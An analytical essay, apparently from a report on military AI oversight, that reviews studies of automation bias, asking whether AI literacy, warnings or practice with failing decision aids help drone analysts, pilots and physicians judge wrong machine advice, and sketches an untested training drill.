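The easiest thing to teach about AI is that it makes mistakes, but whether the resulting distrust is safe depends on what the software advises. An officer who distrusts a recommendation to attack should at worst miss a few targets. Some software could also warn that a vehicle is probably civilian, and an officer who distrusts that warning may kill the people inside.

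In an invented example, a unit plans to strike 100 vehicles, 20 of them civilian. Its software correctly gives warnings for 16 of the civilian vehicles and wrongly gives them for 4 of the 80 military ones. Operators strike every vehicle unless they heed a warning, and a course on AI's failures reduces the share of warnings they heed from three-quarters to half.

| | Before the course | After the course |
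|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings heeded | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| False warnings heeded | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Civilian vehicles struck | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Military vehicles wrongly spared | 3 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The course prevents one mistake but causes four that kill civilians. The crew of the USS Vincennes made a similar error when they mistook an airliner for a descending fighter. The US Navy's investigation found that their combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The Australian cadets who shot the person with the camera might have benefited from trusting their label if it had been more reliable.

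It would be equally simplistic to conclude that soldiers should trust AI more. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the system when a strike would do the most collateral damage. Their caution wasted good intelligence if the system's recommendations were sound, but saved lives if many were wrong. When shown more detail, they followed the system as readily as human advice, but explanations can make people readier to approve bad targets as well as good ones. Training would have to teach soldiers to use the detail to tell good targets from bad.

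A unit for which a wrongful strike is usually worse than a missed target could require more evidence before operators follow a recommendation to strike than before they follow a warning not to. Before writing a course, the unit could test its operators with a mixture of good and bad recommendations and warnings, once at the start of a shift and again near the end of a busy one. If they dismiss sound warnings when fresh and approve bad strikes when tired, they need practice in weighing warnings, and probably a shorter queue.

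## Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

The 2023 Political Declaration assumes that people who understand AI will judge its advice better. If that is right, armed forces could improve oversight by teaching operators how AI works, without building exercises around every tool. In the larger of two experiments that used the same aircraft-identification task, people's background in AI had a small and uneven relationship with how often they followed an algorithm. In the other, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as other young adults, but they were also much better at recognising the aircraft.

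### The aircraft task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) chose the task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones because they wanted a military task that ordinary people could learn in a few minutes. Armies do this with automated help and sometimes get it wrong. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

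Participants learned to classify aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and got feedback after each answer. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features might be completely hidden.

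After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn also varied at random whether the advice was right. Half of it was wrong, so always following it was no better than tossing a coin. Participants did not know how often the advice was wrong.

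About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries in 2022: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Afterwards they answered questions from which Horowitz and Kahn built an "AI background index" running from 0 to 1. It has three parts:

- knowledge, from two quiz questions about AI
- familiarity, from how much people had heard or read about AI, studied it or worked on it
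- experience, from whether they could program, which AI-based products they had used and whether they recognised them as AI

Familiarity and experience each counted for two-fifths of the index and knowledge for one-fifth, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. In the later West Point study, 33 of 236 cadets (14%) got both right, so Kahn and colleagues weighted the three parts equally. They also counted a science or engineering degree as experience, and recalculated the index for the members of the public they compared with the cadets.

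One quiz question is about the types of AI, and the best answer option is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which are ways of training a machine-learning model. A person could know these terms without knowing why an aircraft classifier might fail, so the index measures something closer to AI literacy than AI fluency.

### A small rise in reliance, then a fall

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it. They expected people who knew a little to think they understood it and follow it too readily, and people who knew a lot to see when to question it. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves because they can't see what they are missing.

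The table shows the predicted share of answers that people changed after advice from the algorithm, with other factors such as age, education and country held constant.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures have the expected shape, but the effects are modest. People at the peak of the whole index changed only five more decisions out of 100 than people at the bottom. Skill at the task made at least as much difference. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with 18% for people who got every round right.

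Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low rate of changed answers among people who knew the least about AI as slight algorithm aversion, and the higher rate in the middle as automation bias. But people also change their answers when good advice helps them correct an error, so the curve shows how much they relied on the algorithm but not how well.

Another of their analyses comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. For people who scored below 60% in the practice rounds, it measures the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong. That share rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is the best sign in either experiment that knowing about AI helps people use it. But the analysis leaves out good advice that people ignored, and people with more AI background may also have differed in other ways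 that helped them.

The upper end of the curve is less certain than the table suggests. For the whole index, B, the fitted equation is

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The equation peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31, so by the equation most were still on the rising part of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn's plot of the raw averages peaks much earlier, near the mean score of 0.23. An instructor would therefore get different answers from the equation and the plot about how much AI knowledge is dangerous.

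The equation gives 16% only for an index of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. Only 25 people got the highest knowledge score, by answering both quiz questions correctly, and together they made about 110 decisions with the algorithm's advice. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a little AI knowledge is associated with more reliance, but the evidence about real experts is limited.

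### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

Several recent studies suggest that AI literacy sometimes goes with overconfidence. This would be expected if people with a little knowledge follow AI too readily because they overrate their own understanding.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately, according to WBUR (2026). Robin Welsch, the senior author, called this surprising, according to Futurism's *Mind Games*.

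This fits the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve but not the falling part, where the best-informed people are supposed to be better calibrated. Perhaps few participants knew enough about AI to be on the falling part. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can make sensible decisions about each piece of advice and still misjudge her total score.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched 18 short videos and judged whether AI had made each one. They were right 62.5% of the time. People who rated their own AI literacy higher performed better, but their confidence rose more than their performance. They overestimated how many videos they would get right, how they ranked against other people, and how likely each judgment was to be correct. That last error is probably the most dangerous in an operator, because someone who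 is too sure about a label has no reason to look at the picture again.

The questionnaire may have created part of this link. Its three questions about AI literacy focused on detecting AI-generated content, so people who rate themselves generously would appear both AI-literate and overconfident. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how carefully they used a chatbot in a science task, or how well they did. This gives armies another reason not to use self-ratings to choose who supervises AI. But the two studies that found overconfidence compared people who already differed in AI literacy, rather than following the same people as they learned, so they do not show that learning about AI worsens judgment.

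### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at West Point. The cadets were all taking a compulsory international relations course, so the sample was not limited to those interested in technology. Of the 529 invited, 236 took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

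They counted errors only in the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, because participants might have had no way to check that advice in the harder ones.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with the algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

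The first and last pairs of percentages are the same finding with different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, including those with correct advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

A rough calculation shows that the figures agree. About half the advice was wrong, so cadets should have received wrong advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of 796, or 18.0%. The larger figures better measure what a commander would want to know, which is how often people give in when the software is wrong.

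The count of failures to follow right advice must include many cases where people agreed with the algorithm from the start. Cadets can have received right advice in only about 258 rounds, so 229 failures to follow it would be 89% of them. In most of those rounds they had probably already given the right answer, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, and they had nothing to change. This makes the figures easy to misread. They seem to show that cadets rejected good advice almost half the time, and Kahn and colleagues treat them as evidence that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

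Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. These results don't show whether cadets were too reluctant to accept good advice, or whether they were better or worse than the public at accepting it.

### Did training cause the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' training in AI and military decision-making made them better at using the algorithm, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One was less careful in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military as a whole.

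The most encouraging evidence is that cadets relied more on the adviser when it was described as better tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the instructions described it as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when the instructions said it was still in testing. The public changed almost the same share in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is how calibrated reliance should look when people have only a description to go on. The descriptions were unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy, but cadets had no way of knowing that.

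Cadets resisted advice from a human analyst just as strongly as advice from the algorithm. They changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, while the public changed 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets therefore changed their answers about half as often as the public with either adviser. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the exact levels.) Whatever made cadets different seems to have affected how they treat advice in general. Lessons about how AI works should mainly affect how people treat advice from AI, so they probably don't explain the difference, though military training still could.

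The cadets' greater AI background does not explain the gap either. They averaged 0.41 on the index, compared with the public's 0.25, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve towards good calibration. But the equation fitted to the 2022 survey predicts that people with either score would change their answers at almost the same rate, 24% to 25%.

Kahn and colleagues ran a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice and found that AI background did not predict who would be misled. If cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI, better-informed people within each group should have resisted it better too. The regression does not support the idea that AI knowledge protected anyone, but it could have missed a real effect because it tested only for a straight-line relationship and used a crude index of AI background.

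Skill at the task is a more plausible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, where guessing would get 50%. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer when an adviser disagrees, particularly one described as thoroughly tested, while a cadet who has clearly seen the shape of the tail has a very good reason to. Some of what the paper counts as automation bias among the public may therefore have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

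Skill also affects how often people can be misled, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right at first. If people did as well in the real rounds as in practice, cadets were right at first in about 199 of their 258 wrong-advice rounds and switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 10% of those. The public were right at first in about 414 of 796 and switched in 35% of those. The gap between cadets and the public may therefore be wider than the published one.

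The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the scores did not predict who would be misled. Both findings count against the skill explanation, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. A cadet who can identify 77% of aircraft would get all five right about a quarter of the time, and three or fewer about a third of the time. Adjusting for a score that depends so much on luck removes only part of the effect of skill.

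The two groups also differed in when and where they took the survey. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the three years between the surveys do not matter:

- the aircraft task stayed the same and needs no knowledge of technology
- the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States
- the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, and the age of the public survey does not distort that

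The first reason is sound for the task of recognising aircraft. The second is doubtful. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the 2022 survey, and Kahn and colleagues attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of such tools since then. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a reference may be warier of an algorithm without having taken any course. The third reason assumes what the comparison was meant to test.

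The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. West Point selects its students, and people who want to be army officers may take a military task more seriously than people answering an online survey. Cadets were also more doubtful that AI is more accurate than humans. Those who thought it was outnumbered those who did not by 27 percentage points among the public, but were outnumbered by 7 points among cadets. A fairer test of West Point's teaching would compare new cadets with otherwise similar cadets who have completed the AI curriculum, with both groups tested in the same month.

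Kahn and colleagues add that they measured only commission errors, and that sergeants, older officers and members of other services might behave differently. Their own result supports this caution, because even cadets, who do not yet identify aircraft for a living, differed greatly from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had defended surveying the public in 2022 partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect professionals to do the task differently.

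### Knowing the job

The effect of skill on reliance is easier to see in radiology, because researchers can compare doctors with different amounts of experience on the same images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

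| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, beginners looked as good as experts. Experts did better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced group's score fell by 37 percentage points. A commander who assesses analysts while their software is working well could easily wrongly conclude that they are all equally able to supervise it.

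In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers the experiment well designed but warns against applying its figures to hospitals. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment's abstract also reports no ratings made without a suggestion, so the fall could be partly because the 12 mammograms were harder.

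In a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI, so the false alarms had no visible effect on them.

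These studies compare people with different amounts of experience, so they share some of the weakness of the West Point comparison. Doctors who stay in a speciality for a long time may have been better at it from the beginning. An October 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, comes a little closer to testing instruction in the job itself. The more advanced trainee radiologists had completed a dedicated period of breast imaging, and wrong AI output did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Among early-stage trainees, it nearly halved diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases. But the study did not assign trainees to these groups at random, and the advanced ones had more experience overall.

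Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, point out that studies of similar systems have produced conflicting results on whether experts in a field show automation bias. They recommend that researchers report participants' knowledge of the field, of data analysis and of AI separately. Few studies do this, so it is hard to say how much each kind of knowledge affects automation bias.

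Suppose a detector mislabels a water tanker and two analysts see the label. One has taken a machine learning course and knows that detectors make mistakes on unfamiliar vehicles. The other knows nothing about detectors but has spent two years identifying vehicles from the air. The first has a reason to doubt labels in general, while the second can see that this one is wrong. The medical studies suggest that the second analyst would be less likely to accept the label, though an army would ideally want analysts with both kinds of knowledge.

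Her experience may help less if the software misses a vehicle. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The second analyst could likewise overlook a launcher under netting that she would have recognised at once if she had searched the whole picture herself.

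## Does practising with a system that fails reduce over-reliance?

No course can give an analyst years of experience, so armed forces also need to know whether training can change how she uses a particular aid. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But in Manzey's own experiments in Berlin, trainees who had seen an aid fail checked it more than trainees who had only heard that it could fail, and in the largest experiment they followed its wrong advice less often.

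### The studies behind the 2010 verdict

The review drew on work from the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied students and pilots in simulated cockpits. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka first measured how much an aid affects vigilance. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them what to do.

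The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Of those six, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not.

On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underrated the aid and still relied on it too much, so lowering people's opinion of a tool may not make them check it. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it.

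Skitka's next experiment tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. They received one of three kinds of training.

| What the training told them | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on aids, in two specific ways that they can avoid | 2.59 |

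Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. Adding a second person made no difference either, though the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as help watch the screen. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka reports that the students who learned about automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. The improvement over the group given ordinary training looks real, but the improvement over the group ordered to check is less certain. That gap is only 0.72 errors, each group had about 32 individuals or pairs, and scores within a group typically varied by about two errors. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce such a gap about one time in seven. Only this second comparison separates the effect of explaining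 automation bias from the effect of ordering people to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also concluded in a journal article on crews that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The Marine Corps' rules for GenAI.mil require users to verify outputs and hold them accountable for the results. Neither measure did much by itself in these experiments.

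The word "prevented" in the 2010 verdict is accurate, because even the students who learned about automation bias followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. But they followed about a third fewer than students with ordinary training, which would be a worthwhile result for a briefing that takes a few minutes.

### Meeting a failure during training

The Berlin experiments used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Before accepting the diagnosis, participants can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for only ten seconds. The clicks show researchers what each participant looked at. Participants also have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a communications icon, so checking competes with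 other work.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, summarises an early experiment with 24 people. Some were given false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to estimate usefully how many errors the training prevented.

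Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, a missed alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the procedure. During training, AFIRA failed to report 2 of the 10 faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. The experimenter gave the first group feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure that they had noticed the missed faults. The researchers told both groups that AFIRA could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

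In the test, students dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. AFIRA raised no alarm for the 10th or 13th fault and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the 10th fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the 13th fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

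The percentages represent very few people, apparently two out of 11 and eight out of 10 for the 10th fault, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. After one missed alarm in the test, the group that had only been warned did nearly as well as the others. Training thus taught people something they would otherwise have learned on the job, but in a setting where the mistake did no harm. That is valuable if the first missile launcher an analyst misses might fire on friendly troops.

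The missed alarms did not teach students to doubt diagnoses. The comparison in the last row of the table is imperfect, because both groups had experienced two missed alarms by the time AFIRA gave its wrong diagnosis. But the groups also checked diagnoses equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, before AFIRA had failed in the test. Three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis soon after AFIRA had missed two alarms.

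Bahner and colleagues see some good in this, because it suggests that people can tell a reliable function from an unreliable one. An analyst shouldn't stop using her software's map just because its detector mislabelled a truck. But it also makes training more work, because trainees need to experience each important kind of failure. An analyst who has practised only with wrong labels may still assume that a road is empty if the detector has drawn no boxes on it.

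### First and second failures

Manzey and colleagues tested 88 engineering students to see how long the effect lasts. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that the students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute test. The results therefore apply to people who already knew how to diagnose faults manually.

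Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Those who accepted it found out it was wrong because the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. AFIRA then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
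|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best evidence from Berlin that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking. But it rests on only 11 errors, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from two or three percentage points to nearly 30.

Nearly all of the advantage also came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and these counts are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

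The effect on checking was steadier. Students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis over the long sessions, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking measurably longer. Their stated trust in AFIRA fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they didn't check less as their trust returned. An instructor who had asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off. However, the long sessions lasted only about two hours, and an analyst may use the same detector for months.

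### Why checking may not reveal the error

Manzey and colleagues explain the effect of failures with two feedback loops. While the aid is right, operators check it less, and each skipped check that does no harm makes the next one easier to skip. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one, because it shows operators why checking matters. They then go back to checking the function that failed.

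A check corrects an error only if the operator looks at the right information, takes it in and gives it more weight than the aid's advice. People in the Berlin experiments failed at each of these steps.

In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students diagnose faults, 42 of them with some version of AFIRA. The researchers had warned the students that the aid might be wrong, but it had always been right before. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was easy enough for trained people when they weren't given a wrong answer.

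Only 7 of those 18 students had skipped any of the necessary readings. The other 11 had checked all the readings they needed to tell that AFIRA was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis. Students who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses.

To find out what such people had seen, the researchers stopped the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked about the readings. The 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis fell into three groups:

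- Six had not looked at all the necessary readings.
- Four had looked at them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Mosier and colleagues found something similar among their pilots, who tended to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. In both cases, people seem to have treated what the automation reported as something they had seen themselves.

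This limits what a commander can learn from records of checking. If the software logs that an analyst opened the raw video before confirming a label, the commander knows that the video was on her screen, but not whether she compared the vehicle with the label. It also helps explain why orders to verify do so little, since someone can carry out every step of a check out of habit without paying attention.

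People are also more likely to leave difficult checks unfinished. In the 56-student experiment, students using AFIRA completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones. They could diagnose the most complex faults only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. Students using the most automated version, which carried out repairs itself, were the most likely to skip these adjustments.

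### Telling people which way an aid errs

The Berlin participants who were only warned got a very general warning. A more specific one might work better, and Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested one in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They asked 70 people from a Canadian university to look for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. None of the participants was a trained sonar operator, though some of the researchers worked for Canada's defence research agency.

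A simulated target-recognition aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine, and the aid classified about 83% of images correctly. The researchers ran it at two settings, one with fewer false alarms and more misses, and the other with more false alarms and fewer misses. We can calculate from the published counts how likely an image was to contain a mine when the aid drew a box and when it did not.

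| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that a box marks a real mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an image without a box contains a mine | 20% | 12% |

Knowing the system's setting could help an operator decide where to look. If it is set to give few false alarms, the bigger danger is something the system missed, so she should use any spare time to search the images without boxes. She has more reason to doubt the boxes when the setting produces many false alarms.

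The researchers told one group, but not the other, which setting the aid was using and how often to expect false alarms. When the aid reported mines more readily, uninformed participants did too, although mines were no more common. Informed participants' reporting changed less, and they trusted the aid more, but they were not significantly better at telling images with mines from images without them.

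Practice made a clearer difference. Participants got 70% of images right in their first block of trials without the aid and 84% in a later one. With the aid they got 81% or 82%, so by that later block they did no better with it than without.

The information itself may have been part of the problem. According to the script in the paper, the aid would give false alarms on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those are the rates for images without a mine. The rates for all images were half as high. The script also implies that the setting with more false alarms would find fewer mines, when it found more. This could be a printing error, but if participants heard it, it misinformed them about which setting would miss more mines. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people how likely an alert is to be correct, which is closer to what an operator has to judge.

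The experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether experiencing failures works better than being told about them. No group trained on the aid's failures, and participants got no feedback while using it, so they may not have recognised many of its mistakes. The Berlin experiments isolate the effect of experience better, since every participant got the warning and only some experienced a failure. But no participant in those experiments got precise information about how AFIRA tended to fail. A fairer comparison would give one group accurate failure rates and another group a few failures with feedback, then test both on the same errors.

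### What a military drill might contain

The Berlin experiments did not recruit participants from armed forces or involve weapons. The following drill for the drone analyst is therefore inferred from the results and has not been tested.

1. She learns to identify vehicles without the software and passes a test, as the Berlin students did with faults.
2. She uses the software on recorded video while also answering a radio and keeping a log. For a while all its labels are right, so that checking starts to feel unnecessary.
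3. Without warning, the instructor introduces failures of each function she relies on. These should include a wrong label, a launcher with no box, and a wrong label with a high confidence score.
4. The instructor stops the video straight after some of her decisions and asks what she saw. If she never looked at the wheels, she needs a better checking routine. If she looked but reports wheels that weren't there, she needs to practise describing the vehicle before reading the label. If she saw the contradiction and confirmed the label anyway, the instructor should ask why, since she may have thought she had no authority to disagree.
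5. She finds out about every error she missed.

In the Berlin simulator, people soon saw from a red light that they had accepted a wrong diagnosis. A real analyst may never find out that the launcher she reported was a water tanker, so she might learn nothing about her imperfect software's failures even after months of using it. Practising with the software switched off is not an adequate substitute for practising with software that fails. It would keep up her skill at identifying vehicles, but it would give her no practice at resisting wrong suggestions, just as the students who diagnosed faults by hand and got 13 out of 14 right had none to resist.

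The drill should also include many unusual vehicles that the software labels correctly. Otherwise, she may learn only to reject more labels. Manzey and colleagues counted how many students followed AFIRA's final diagnosis, which was wrong, but they did not report whether an early failure made students reject more of its correct diagnoses.

Any schedule for repeating this practice is a guess. Repeating it after each major software update seems sensible, because an update may change which failures are common and people learn about failures one kind at a time.

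All these findings come from older or simulated automation, so they don't establish how people respond to failures of current AI. AFIRA chose from a short list of faults, and its wrong diagnoses always clearly contradicted readings that participants could call up. Blurred video may not contradict an AI's wrong label as clearly, and a chatbot's summary may contain an error that no single source reveals. A chatbot can also fail in far more ways than an instructor could rehearse. If lessons about its failures are as specific as those about AFIRA's, a sergeant who has practised spotting invented regulations may still miss a false claim about a bridge, and instructors would do best to rehearse the errors that could get people killed.

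## Do courses in AI literacy reduce over-reliance?

Instructors can't rehearse every way a chatbot might fail, but a general course about AI might give people habits that protect them against unfamiliar errors. The closest trials on professionals come from medicine, where physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice. Few studies have compared people who took a lesson with people who did not, and their results are mixed.

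Like operators, physicians judge incomplete evidence under time pressure, and their mistakes can kill. If a long course leaves physicians open to a plausible wrong answer, an army has little reason to expect a shorter one to make its analysts immune. The size of the effect transfers much less well, because the physicians worked from written cases, with about 12 minutes for each and other diagnostic resources available, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An analyst looking at blurred video may have only seconds to decide, face an enemy who uses decoys, and have far less professional education than a doctor.

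### Trained physicians and a misleading chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically, and it was about 27 times as long as the Marine Corps' basic one.

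Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know the group assignments, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

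| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Use of the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

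The averages also understate the drop in the cases with errors, because they include three cases with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score in the other three fell by about 28 points. But half of this group's advice was wrong by design, so the drop would probably be smaller where errors are rarer.

### What a trial with two trained groups can prove

Everyone in this trial had taken the course. Random assignment therefore reveals what bad advice does to trained physicians, but not what the course did for them. Measuring that would take two more groups, of untrained physicians with good and bad advice, and a subtraction:

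protection from the course = fall among untrained physicians − fall among trained physicians

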